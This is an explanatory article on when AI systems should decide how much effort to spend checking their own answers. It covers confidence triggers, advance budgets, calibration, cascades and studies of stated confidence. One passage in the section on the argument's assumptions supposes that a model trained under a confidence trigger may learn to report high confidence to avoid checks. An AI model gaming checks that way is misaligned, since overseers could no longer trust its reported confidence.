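# Should AI models decide how hard to check an answer before or after seeing it?

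## What does it mean to set checking effort before or after an answer?

A language model can check its own answer by rereading its working, solving the problem again, running code or looking something up. It can then keep the answer or replace it. Checking takes computation, sometimes a lot, so a system that uses such a model needs a rule for how much to check each answer. *Verification effort is* the computation used to check an answer, as distinct from producing it.

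There are two kinds of rules for deciding how much to check an answer. With a *confidence trigger*, after the model answers, the system checks the answer only if the model's confidence in it is below a threshold. An *advance budget* sets the amount of checking before the model answers.

A trigger lets through every *confident error*, which is a wrong answer whose confidence lies above the threshold. The *missed-error share* is the fraction of all wrong answers that escape this way. If a model gets 20 answers wrong and 8 of them score above the threshold, the share is 40%. An advance budget ignores confidence, so it can check confident errors too, but it uses many of its checks on answers that were already right. Those checks waste effort and can do harm, because a check can turn a right answer into a wrong one (a *harmful change*) as well as a wrong answer into a right one (a *repair*).

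Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) classify all this as *test-time scaling* in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*. Test-time scaling means getting better results from a finished model by spending more computation on search, verification or tools while it is in use, typically without lasting change to the model.

### One question from start to finish

*Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with a multiple-choice question: "Google Maps and other highway and street GPS services have replaced what?" The options are united states, mexico, countryside, atlas and oceans.

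The model receives a prompt containing the question and any instructions from the developer. It may write out some reasoning (a *chain of thought*) before answering. If it answers "atlas", the system then computes a confidence score for that answer, perhaps 0.8, and either accepts the answer or sends it to a checker, which is often the same model with a new prompt. Whatever answer remains after this step is the final answer.

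A developer or the system can set the level of effort at several points on this path. Before any prompt arrives, a developer can fix one level for every question. Once the prompt is in, the system can use the question to judge difficulty, since a commonsense question about atlases looks easier than a long geometry problem. While the model is reasoning, it can stop early or continue, depending on how the work is going. After the model answers, the system can use the question, the working, the answer and the confidence number.

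Lewis-Lim and colleagues decide how much effort to use after the model's first answer. The model first answers without reasoning. If the confidence score reaches a threshold, τ, that answer stands. Otherwise, the model answers the question again with reasoning. This is a confidence trigger, although they aimed to save tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) rather than to catch errors.

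### Three choices inside "before" and "after"

Someone who proposes to "check after answering" has usually made three separate choices at once. The first is whether the system sets the amount of checking before or after the answer exists. The second is what evidence it uses to set that amount, which might be nothing at all, the question, the answer, the model's stated confidence, or some outward sign of trouble. The third is whether the checker sees the first answer.

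A decision made after the answer doesn't have to depend on the model's confidence. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, marks a response "incomplete" if the model hits its token limit before finishing, and a program could rerun every such response without knowing how confident the model was. A developer could also decide by content, checking every answer that names a drug dose or deletes a file, or run a *random audit*, which checks a randomly chosen fraction of answers.

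Timing matters mainly because it limits the evidence available for deciding how hard to check. In a random audit, someone tosses a coin to decide whether to check an answer. It makes no difference whether the toss comes before or after the model answers, as long as the model doesn't know the result while answering. The audit is an advance budget either way, because the toss uses no information from the answer.

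Nor does an advance budget have to be uniform. It can be the same for all questions, but it can also depend on the question (five checks for an integral, none for a capital city) or on a lottery. Lewis-Lim and colleagues use a lottery as their yardstick. If a fraction *r* of questions goes to the reasoning mode at random, the expected accuracy is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_r = (1-r)\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{direct}} + r\,\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{reasoning}}$$

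If direct answers are right 60% of the time and reasoned answers are right 80% of the time, sending half the questions to reasoning at random gives an average accuracy of 70%. A confidence signal that sends the same share of questions (*r*) to reasoning must exceed 70% to improve on random selection.

Whether the model sees its first answer while checking is also a separate choice. In an *answer-hidden check*, the model solves the question again without seeing its first answer. Otherwise, it gets the answer back and looks for mistakes. Either kind of check can follow a trigger or an advance budget. One setup that Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested combines the two kinds. The model sees its answer when rating it, but after a low rating it starts again from the question alone.

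### Where a confidence number comes from

The most direct source is the model's *token probabilities*. A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking from the likely ones, so every answer comes with a record of how probable each of its tokens was. One summary of that record is *perplexity*. To get it, multiply the probabilities of the answer's *T* tokens, take the *T*-th root and divide 1 by the result:

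$$\mathrm{PPL} = \frac{1}{\sqrt[T]{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T}}$$

Higher perplexity means lower confidence. If the model answers our question with the single token "D" at probability 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25; at probability 0.4, it is 2.5. Another summary is the *margin*, the gap in probability between the most likely and second most likely predictions. If "D" has probability 0.8 and "C" has 0.1, the margin is 0.7. Both measures can mislead in longer answers, because a token can be improbable due to its wording ("road atlas" where "atlas" would do) even when the claim isn't doubtful.

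A variant called P(True) also uses a token probability, but one from a second pass. The system shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and takes the probability of "A" as the confidence.

A *stated percentage* is simpler. The model is prompted to write a number after its answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a range of 0.0 to 1.0. This works with any model that can follow an instruction, though the number is only more text from the same model.

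*Agreement among repeated samples* takes more computation. The system asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and counts how often the answers match. If seven of ten answers are "atlas", the score is 0.7. The measure is coarse, since ten samples can only give scores in tenths. For free-form answers, the system must first decide which ones mean the same thing. *Semantic entropy* does this by grouping equivalent answers and measuring how spread out the groups are. Lewis-Lim and colleagues left out such methods because they wanted signals with little overhead. Each extra sample is also already an answer-hidden check, because it is a fresh attempt at the question made without access to the first. A trigger based on agreement has therefore done some checking before it decides whether to check, and a fair comparison has to count that computation.

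### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence number can be good in two quite different ways. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy: of the answers that get 70%, about 70% should be right. The usual measure is *expected calibration error* (ECE), which *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) defines by sorting answers into *M* bins by confidence and averaging the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin, weighted by the bin's size:

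$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|$$

*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures it. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC through a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

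Suppose a model answers ten questions, gets seven right, and reports 70% confidence in every answer. It is perfectly calibrated on these questions, because its confidence matches its accuracy. But its confidence can't help find the three errors. Every right answer has the same confidence as every wrong one, so AUROC is 0.5 and no threshold can separate them. A trigger that checks answers below 60% confidence would check none and miss all three errors, and one set at 80% would check all ten.

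A second model gets the same seven answers right and the same three wrong, but assigns 99% confidence to the right ones and 89% to the wrong ones.

| | Confidence, right answers | Confidence, wrong answers | ECE (ten equal bins) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second model | 99% | 89% | 0.27 | 1 |

The second model is badly overconfident, but it is ideal for a trigger because a threshold at 95% sends only the three errors to be checked.

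*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* rates AUROC as less useful for deployment than calibration because AUROC ignores whether the confidence numbers mean anything. A model could inflate all its confidences by the same amount and keep the same score. That objection is fair if a user will read the number to decide how far to rely on the answer. But AUROC matters more for a confidence trigger, which depends only on which answers fall below a line. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers AUROC for the related reason that stated confidences are often on the wrong scale but may still be in the right order. Calibration still helps to place the trigger's line, since nobody could guess 95% for the second model without first marking some of its answers.

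Real models fall between the two. A simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) uses a well-calibrated confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71, which the paper finds consistent with the average in the literature. The simulated model is wrong 25% of the time and uses *selective prediction*, answering only when confidence is high enough and otherwise abstaining or passing the question on. It has to discard 52% of its right answers to reduce the error rate among its remaining answers to 5%. The share of right answers discarded drops below 5% only once AUROC reaches about 0.95, far above any method the paper found for questions that depend on knowledge.

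By those figures, 75 of every 100 answers are right and 25 are wrong. About 39 of the right answers and 23 of the wrong ones fall below the threshold. A trigger that checks every answer below the threshold would therefore check about 62 answers and still miss about two errors.

### Where the question comes from

In machine learning, this question goes back to the *reject option*, which lets a classifier decline to classify. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace its study to 1970 papers by Chow and by Hellman. Chow's model, as presented in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, assigns penalties to errors and rejections and minimises the expected total, so a classifier abstains when the expected penalty for answering exceeds the penalty for abstaining. Hendrickx and colleagues also make a distinction very close to deciding before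 or after an answer. A *separated* rejector looks only at the input and can reject it before the classifier runs. This saves computation, but the rejector can't learn from the classifier's mistakes, and in practice it mostly catches inputs unlike the training data. A *dependent* rejector also looks at the classifier's output, usually through a confidence score. It can spot ambiguous cases among familiar inputs, but its reliability depends on the quality of that score.

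A second root is the effort to let neural networks decide how long to compute. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, noted that the experimenter normally has to set the amount of computation in advance. He added a unit that outputs a number between 0 and 1 after each step, and the network halts once the running total reaches 0.99. Without a penalty for time, such a network keeps computing for as long as it can, so Graves added one and found the results quite sensitive to the size of this penalty. One task was to tell whether a string of up to 64 binary digits holds an odd number of ones. Networks without the halting unit got almost 40% of cases wrong, while networks with it and a small penalty got under 5% wrong. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared the adaptive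 network with one that takes the same number of extra steps on every input. The two performed equally well on the tasks they studied, so the improvement there seems to have come from the extra steps, and choosing their number for each input added little.

Psychologists make a similar distinction when they study *metacognition*, a person's knowledge of their own thinking. They ask people to predict whether they will get a question right, or to rate their confidence after answering.

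### How current products set effort

The leading developers all offer an effort setting, and all leave some of the decision to the model. *Effort*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, lists five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Most Claude models default to high, but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to medium. Anthropic calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude judges how complex each request is and decides, within the set level, whether to think before responding and for how long. It may answer a simple factual question without thinking.

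OpenAI's levels run from "none" to "max", though each model accepts only some of them (GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't accept "none"). Its models also use fewer tokens on simpler tasks within a level. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that Gemini models also adjust their reasoning to the request by default, and that developers can set a thinking level as well, which for Gemini 3.8 Flash is low, medium or high. All three companies also offer a hard cap on output tokens, which cuts the response off even if it is unfinished.

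None of these settings controls checking effort alone. Anthropic's effort setting applies to every token in a response, so it affects both producing an answer and checking it. Anthropic warns that in long agent prompts Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a check at low effort. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, lists "how much it verifies" among the things the level controls in Anthropic's coding tool.

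The user picks the effort level beforehand, but Claude revises its plan as results come in. In Hallie's example, Claude plans to test three hypotheses about a bug, finds the bug with the first check, and drops the other two. Hallie says the level sets how thorough and how certain Claude needs to be before it treats a task as done. A user who raises the level in advance therefore also raises a confidence threshold that Claude applies later.

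## Why should deciding after the answer be better in principle?

A system that decides after seeing the answer has more evidence, and in theory extra evidence can't make a well-run decision worse. The statistician I. J. Good proved a version of this in 1967.

### Good's theorem

*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) describes the puzzle behind Good's note. The philosopher A. J. Ayer imagined someone thinking of betting on a horse named Eclipse. The bettor could work out one probability of a win from the fact that the champion jockey is riding, and another from that fact plus many others about the race. Each probability could be correct relative to its own evidence, so the puzzle is why the bettor should prefer the second. Good answered that if the extra evidence is free, a bettor who considers it before betting can expect to do at least as well as one who ignores it.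 Frank Ramsey had sketched a similar result in the 1920s, and the logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931.

Suppose an agent has to choose one of several actions and can make an observation first. Let *V(a, e)* be the value of action *a* when the observation turns out to be *e*, multiplied by the probability of *e*. An agent that chooses without looking must take the same action whatever *e* would have been. An agent that looks can pick a different action for each *e*:

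$$\underbrace{\sum_e \max_a V(a,e)}_{\text{look, then choose}} \;\ge\; \underbrace{\max_a \sum_e V(a,e)}_{\text{choose without looking}}$$

The left side can't be smaller, because the agent that looks can still take the other agent's action whatever it sees. It is larger if some possible observation would lead that agent to a better action.

In our case the actions are "accept" and "check", and the observation is the answer with its confidence score. A controller (the part of the system that decides whether to check) that sees the answer can still follow any plan made in advance. If the plan was to check every integral, the controller can do that, but it can also skip a check when the answer gives good reason to. The best rule for deciding after the answer is therefore never worse than the best plan made before it.

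The theorem applies to the best late rule, which uses both the question and the answer. A trigger that uses only the confidence score can't reproduce a budget set from the question, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will do at least as well.

Seeing the answer can also add almost nothing. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, tested semantic entropy, the measure of disagreement among repeated answers, as a signal for passing a question from a small model to a large one. It performed well on synthetic arithmetic, but a rule that only counted the digits and operations in the question, without running any model, did almost exactly as well. The answers did add something on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Semantic entropy identified the small model's mistakes there with an AUROC of 0.871, and using it to choose which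 questions to pass on beat choosing at random by up to nine percentage points of accuracy at equal cost.

### When a check is worth its cost

Let *c* be the true chance that an answer is right, *r* the chance that a check repairs a wrong answer, and *h* the chance that it spoils a right one. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and a check costs *k*. Without a check, the expected value is *c*. After a check, the answer is right if it was right and survived, or if it was wrong and the check repaired it, which has probability *c*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *c*)*r*. Subtracting *c* gives the gain, and the system should check when the gain exceeds the cost:

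$$(1-c)\,r - c\,h > k \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad c < \frac{r-k}{r+h}$$

If a check corrects half of all wrong answers (*r* = 0.5), makes 2% of right ones wrong (*h* = 0.02) and takes effort worth a twentieth of a right answer (*k* = 0.05), the threshold is 0.45/0.52, or about 0.865.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on one type of question. A controller that knows only this should check every answer, for a net gain of 0.034 each. But suppose that, once the model has answered, half of its answers have a 98% chance of being right and the other half have a 62% chance. Checking the first half loses 0.060 per answer, and checking the second half gains 0.128. A late controller checks only the second half and gains 0.064 per question overall, nearly twice the gain from checking everything, with half the checks. If the two groups had been at 84% and 76%, both would have been below the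 threshold, so the late controller would also have checked every answer and gained nothing by waiting.

By design, the rule leaves some confident errors unchecked. Among 1,000 answers with a true 95% chance of being right, 50 are wrong. Checking all 1,000 would correct 25 of those errors but make 19 right answers wrong, a net gain of six right answers for resources worth 50. So a missed-error share above zero doesn't by itself mean that a trigger is badly set.

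*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same accounting to models that revise their own answers, and reports rates that differ widely between models. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B repaired 48% and spoiled 4%. At a cost of 0.05, checking is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of being right is below about 0.55 for the first model and 0.82 for the second. On yes/no reading questions, Llama-3.1-70B repaired 35% and spoiled 5.4%, so even at zero cost, checking is worthwhile only below about 0.87. The model was already right 89% of the time, and revising every answer lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points.

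A developer may also consider a harmful change worse than a missed repair, and Zhang's formula includes a weight for this. If making a right answer wrong counts five times as much as repairing a wrong one, the threshold in our example drops from 0.865 to 0.75.

### More than one check

The checking rule applies, on a small scale, what AI researchers call the *value of computation*. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when Matheson and Good each proposed choosing computations by how much they were expected to improve a decision. Russell and Wefald then developed it in work that includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition as the expected improvement in the decision from doing a computation and continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computations involved. When no computation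 has positive value, the agent should stop computing and act.

The words "continuing optimally" matter because our rule considers only one check. Suppose a system takes a majority vote and keeps the first answer in a tie. One more attempt can't overturn that answer, but two more could. A rule that looks only one step ahead therefore gives the next attempt no value and stops. Hay and colleagues found that one-step rules tend to stop too early for this reason, though whenever such a rule favours another computation, the optimal policy also continues. They also proved that the optimal policy's average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If an answer has a 95% chance of being right, perfect information is worth at most 0.05, so at our cost per check the average can't exceed one check.

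In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that the repair rate *r* and the harmful-change rate *h* stay the same from round to round. Accuracy then approaches *r*/(*r* + *h*), wherever it started. They followed eight models through five rounds, and the measured accuracy stayed close to the predicted curve. With our rates, the limit is about 0.96, and answers that start at an accuracy of 0.75 rise to 0.86, then 0.913, then 0.938. The first two rounds gain 0.110 and 0.053, which are both above the 0.05 needed to justify a round, but the third gains only 0.025.

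A check is also useless if its result can't change what the system does. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) analyzes this for agents that can act, verify or abstain. As the harm from a wrong action grows, verification becomes more worthwhile at first, but it can then stop being worthwhile because the agent does better to abstain immediately.

### What the argument assumes

An advance budget can beat the best late rule only if one of the argument's assumptions fails. Skyrms lists the assumptions behind Good's theorem in *The Value of Knowledge*, and each has a counterpart in checking.

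The agent must read the evidence correctly, which for a trigger means that its confidence must be calibrated. Suppose a group of answers has a stated confidence of 0.95 but is right only 75% of the time. The trigger, which checks only answers with confidence below 0.865, skips them all. Checking one would gain 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.11, and a check is worthwhile if it gains more than 0.05, so each skipped answer loses 0.06. An advance budget that checked everything would avoid that loss.

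Skyrms shows that Good's result holds for very loosely described kinds of learning, provided the agent trusts its future beliefs. This means that if it learned that it would later give a claim probability *p*, it should give the claim probability *p* now. For a confidence score, the natural counterpart of this trust is calibration. Skyrms's example of a failure is Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to convince him, wrongly, that the rocks are harmless. He arranges beforehand not to hear the song, and to be unable to act on it if he does. A developer who expects a model to be highly confident in its wrong answers has a similar reason to fix the checks in advance. But unlike Ulysses, the developer can mark a sample of answers, discover that those scored 0.95 are right 75% of the time, and correct the score.

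An agent can read the evidence correctly and still choose badly. Zhang trained gates to decide whether a model should revise its first answer, based on that answer and its confidence. Qwen3-Coder-30B was right 56% of the time on a test of causal reasoning, and revising every answer raised that to 84%. With the gate, it stayed at 56%. The gate could have matched the 84% by allowing every revision, but it hadn't learned to do so.

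Looking must also be free. The answer itself usually is, since the system has to produce one anyway, but a confidence score may not be. Pishehvar and colleagues drew ten answers from the small model for every question before deciding whether to call the large one. If a large-model answer costs γ times as much as a small-model one, and a share *s* of questions goes on to the large model, this saves money compared with always calling the large model only when

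$$\gamma > \frac{10}{1-s}$$

At *s* = 30%, the large model has to cost more than 14.3 times as much as the small one for the signal to save anything. One of their pairs differed in size by a factor of about 12, so the signal cost more than it could save, however well it ranked the answers. Similarly, a trigger that relies on repeated samples can cost more than checking every answer. Waiting for the answer also takes time, whereas a system that decides in advance to run an answer-hidden check can run it alongside the first attempt.

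Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get more free information and put off its decision. If it always does so, it never acts. One remedy he gives is a time limit, so even a model that decides how hard to check after seeing the answer may need a limit on checking set in advance.

The argument for deciding afterwards assumes that looking at the answer doesn't change the situation. Skyrms illustrates this condition with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. He lights it to make sure it's dry, so it's no longer usable when he needs it. Similarly, a model's first answer could spoil a later check if seeing that answer makes the model more inclined to agree with it.

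Finally, the rule must not change how the model behaves later. The theorem compares two ways of handling the same fixed situation. If developers later train the model under a trigger, it may learn to report high confidence to avoid checks, and a score of 0.95 would no longer mean what it did when they set the threshold.

### When calibrated confidence picks the wrong answers

Even perfect calibration gives the system only *c*. The checking rule also needs *r* and *h*, which usually vary between questions. If they didn't, the gain from a check would fall steadily as *c* rose, and a confidence threshold would work perfectly. Suppose a model gives an obscure birth date with a 40% chance of being right, and a check without outside sources would repair a wrong date only 5% of the time. With *h* at 0.02, the gain is 0.022, less than the 0.05 needed to justify a check. Suppose the model also does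 a long sum with a 90% chance of being right, and a calculator would repair 90% of errors and spoil 1% of right answers. That gain is 0.081, so the sum is worth checking. A rule that checks answers below 0.865 confidence would wrongly check the date and wrongly skip the sum.

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, analyse this problem for a *cascade*, in which a model that uses little compute answers first and a *deferral rule* decides whether to call one that uses more. They prove that the best rule calls the second model when its chance of being right exceeds the first model's by more than a penalty for the extra compute. This is our checking rule if the "second model" is the check, since the checked answer's chance of being right minus *c*, the first answer's chance, is (1 − *c*)*r* − *ch*. Confidence in the first answer is enough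 if ranking cases from lowest to highest confidence also ranks them from largest to smallest difference. This holds, for example, when the second model is equally reliable on every input.

They tested the idea on image classifiers, using a second model that specialized in dogs because it was trained on every dog picture but as few as 2% of the others. The confidence rule sent it any picture the first model was unsure about, including many that it handled worse than the first model did. The rule also did badly when the training labels for some classes were random. The first model was rightly unsure about those classes, but the second did no better, so using it didn't help. The rule also failed when some classes were rare in training and common in testing, because it didn't account for the larger model being better at the rare ones.

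With their remedy, the decision still comes after the first answer. They trained a small network to predict, from the first model's output, how much better the second model would do. The network beat confidence alone in all three settings, but it could overfit when the second model's strengths were hard to predict. Confidence alone was already hard to beat in the ordinary case of two general-purpose models.

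Pishehvar and colleagues describe the same problem for language models. On easy questions the small model is already right, and on the hardest ones both models fail, so calling the large model helps most on questions of medium difficulty. On GSM8K, the number of steps in the reference solution barely predicted whether calling the large model would help (AUROC 0.522, where 0.5 is chance). On a set of questions about obscure facts, neither model had the knowledge, so passing a question to the large model was the wrong remedy however low the small model's confidence was.

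*CODA* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) starts from nearly the opposite assumption, that extra reasoning tokens help at least as much on hard questions as on easy ones. The paper's principle is that a model should reason until more tokens would add too little accuracy to justify the extra computation, and it uses the assumption to explain why hard questions should get more tokens. The assumption is plausible for questions the model can eventually solve, but not for those it can't. The training method doesn't depend on the assumption, because it rewards longer reasoning on hard questions only when the answer is right.

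Whether deferring helps also depends on the kind of error. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) passed one detector's least confident judgements to another. For three types of hallucination, accuracy was highest when 20–30% of cases were passed on. For another type, accuracy fell at every deferral rate tested.

### Using the question and the answer together

*A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) puts early and late decisions into one framework. *Routing* picks a model from the question alone, like a budget set in advance, while *cascading* looks at each answer before deciding whether to go on, like a trigger. The combined method, *cascade routing*, estimates the quality and cost of every option, including stopping, at each step and takes the one with the best balance. It then updates the estimates with the new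 answer and chooses again.

In this framework, waiting for an answer helps only if the answer gives a clearly better estimate of quality than the question did. An ordinary confidence threshold is optimal only under narrow conditions. For example, the remaining models' expected quality and cost must be the same on every question. Dekoninck and colleagues tested two opposite situations. On SWE-Bench, which asks models to fix real software bugs, the system ran the benchmark's own tests on each answer, so it knew exactly which fixes worked. On a mixture of maths and coding problems, the system chose between a maths model and a coding model, and the type of question was the best guide. The scores below average quality over a range of cost budgets.

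| Strategy | SWE-Bench, ten models | Maths and coding mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing models without quality estimates | 40.5 | 45.2 |
| Routing | 40.5 | 58.2 |
| Cascade with a fixed threshold | 38.5 | 47.0 |
| Cascade with updated estimates | 53.2 | 48.7 |
| Cascade routing | 54.2 | 58.2 |

Routing gained nothing on SWE-Bench, as expected when the question provides little information. The threshold cascade also did badly there, which is surprising because it had test results showing whether each fix worked. A test result is only pass or fail, so a threshold can either accept every fix or require a pass. It cannot stop trying to fix a bug that the remaining models are unlikely to fix. On the mixture, the threshold cascade fell 11 points behind routing because it did not use the type of question. Cascade routing matched or beat the other strategies on both SWE-Bench and the mixture.

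These tests were favourable because each supplied one very good source of evidence. When Dekoninck and colleagues had only noisy estimates from token probabilities, cascade routing led the other strategies by at most 1.2 points. In *System Switch* (2026), a fast model passed its least confident decisions to a slower one that reasons first. This beat passing on decisions at random only when the fast model's confidence was informative. Choosing by confidence was no better than choosing at random for the two fast models that were most accurate without special training.

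## Does a model judge its chances better after answering?

Models usually judge their chances better after answering, but often only slightly. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked seven models for their confidence before and after answering questions on three subjects. The later confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and subject, but the median gain in AUROC was only 0.04. On some longer tasks, the earlier estimate did better.

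### Two different chances

Before answering, a model can only estimate its chance of solving the question. Afterwards, it can estimate the chance that this particular answer is right. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write the two as

$$p_{\text{question}} = P(c=1 \mid x) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{answer}} = P(c=1 \mid x, z, \hat{y})$$

Here *x* is the question, *z* is the model's reasoning, *ŷ* is its answer, and *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The chance on the left is an average over all the attempts the model might make, while the one on the right is for the attempt it made.

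In one of their examples, one person catches flu and 196 people are infected after two rounds. The model had to find how many people each infected person infects per round, as a whole number. Before trying, it gave itself an 80% chance of being right. It then set up an equation that had no whole-number solution, guessed 14 when the answer was 13, and lowered its confidence to 30%. The lack of a whole-number solution was evidence that this attempt had gone wrong, which the model could not have predicted from the question alone.

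An early estimate can't distinguish a good attempt at a question from a bad one, so it is limited in how well it can rank answers. Suppose a model solves half of its questions 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Even if its early estimates matched these rates exactly, their AUROC would be only 0.74, while late estimates could in principle reach 1. But if the model always solved some questions and always failed the rest, perfect early estimates would also reach 1.

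In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic used the P(True) score to estimate the chance that a particular answer was right. They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, without reference to any particular answer. The models did this well, and P(IK) rose when the prompt included a relevant source or a hint. But the models struggled to keep P(IK) calibrated on new kinds of task.

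### Training a model to state both

Finlay and Kurien's group, at Cohere Labs, trained models to state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. In training, each model attempted every problem 32 times. The target for the first number was the share of those attempts that succeeded, while the target for the second was 1 if the attempt being scored succeeded and 0 if it failed. The reward fell with the square of the gap between each number and its target.

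Suppose 24 of the 32 attempts succeed. If the late number also had a target of 0.75, the model would get the highest reward by stating 75% after every attempt, including the eight failures, so it would learn to ignore its own working. Giving the early number a target of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure would do less harm. The best early number would still be 75%, because the average minimises squared error, but the model would have to learn it from noisier rewards.

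Finlay and colleagues trained two models, one with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and one with 30 billion, on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. Besides the reward for the early number, the models received rewards for right answers and for following the format. When all the rewards applied from the start, the early number narrowed to a handful of values and stayed that way. So they rewarded only the early number and the format for the first 400 of the 500 training steps in the smaller model and the first 100 in the larger.

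Their main results evaluate only the model's estimate of its chances after answering. On new maths problems, the 7B model's expected calibration error was 0.028, about half that of the best rival method (0.059), and its AUROC of 0.806 was the highest. The 30B model also had the lowest calibration error, 0.022, but two rival methods had slightly higher AUROCs than its 0.797.

To test whether the targets mattered, the researchers swapped them, so that the early number was trained towards 1 or 0 and the late number towards the success rate. On three sets of questions unlike the training problems, the swapped version always had a higher calibration error. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 30B model's error was 0.143 with swapped targets and 0.025 with matched ones. On maths, swapping worsened the 30B model's calibration but slightly improved the 7B model's. The training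 schedules may explain part of the 30B difference, since the swapped version spent 400 steps on its opening stage.

Two of the rival methods allow a more direct comparison of early and late confidence, because both train the model's confidence towards its success rate on the question, but one asks for it before the reasoning and the other after the answer. On the maths problems, AUROC was higher for confidence given after the answer, at 0.793 versus 0.681 for the 7B model and 0.787 versus 0.508 for the 30B model. These gaps probably exaggerate the benefit of waiting, because the early confidence scores were nearly the same for every question. Training had failed to produce a useful early estimate, but the question may still have contained useful evidence.

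The models trained with both numbers show a similar pattern. Before reasoning, the 7B model's average confidence on maths problems was 16 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and after answering the gap was 29 points. In the 30B model, the gap grew from 2 points to 22. That model's confidence before reasoning averaged about 93%, though it got 82% of its answers right. After answering, it lowered its confidence by 7 points for right answers and 27 points for wrong ones.

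### What models state before and after

Kale did no such training for the stated estimates. Each model first had to estimate its chance of success without solving the problem. It then answered, and in a separate prompt it estimated the chance that its answer was right. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The nine datasets covered factual recall, logic and maths.

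| Model | Subject | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Facts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| | Logic | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| | Maths | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Facts | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| | Logic | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| | Maths | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Five open models (average) | Facts | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
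| | Logic | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| | Maths | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

The only large gain in AUROC was for Claude in maths, where its early confidence was no better than chance. Most of the other gains are smaller than the uncertainty in the individual figures, so the case for late confidence depends on how consistently AUROC improved. Claude's early estimate was slightly better calibrated than its late one on facts, and it ranked answers to logic questions better (AUROC of 0.77 against 0.70).

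*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026), a paper from October, reports on the same two commercial models in English and Marathi, an Indian language. Of the 24 English figures for the two models, 22 match the July paper's after rounding, even though the October paper names a different maths dataset, so it isn't an independent check of the English results. The two figures that differ are both calibration errors on logic. GPT-5.4's early error is 0.48 in October and 0.38 in July. Claude's late error is 0.47 in October and 0.27 in July, so in the October paper Claude's calibration on logic puzzles got worse after answering, the reverse of the July result. The evidence that answering helps Claude on logic is therefore weak.

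Translating the questions into Marathi changed little, raising calibration error by at most 0.051. Both models did much worse on 201 questions that Marathi speakers wrote about local events. GPT-5.4's AUROC on these was 0.52 before answering and 0.58 after, and Claude's was 0.56 and 0.62. Answering helped about as much as it had on English trivia, but the estimates made afterward were still poor. Kale notes that the local questions also differ from the translated ones in other ways, so their local subject matter may not fully explain the worse results.

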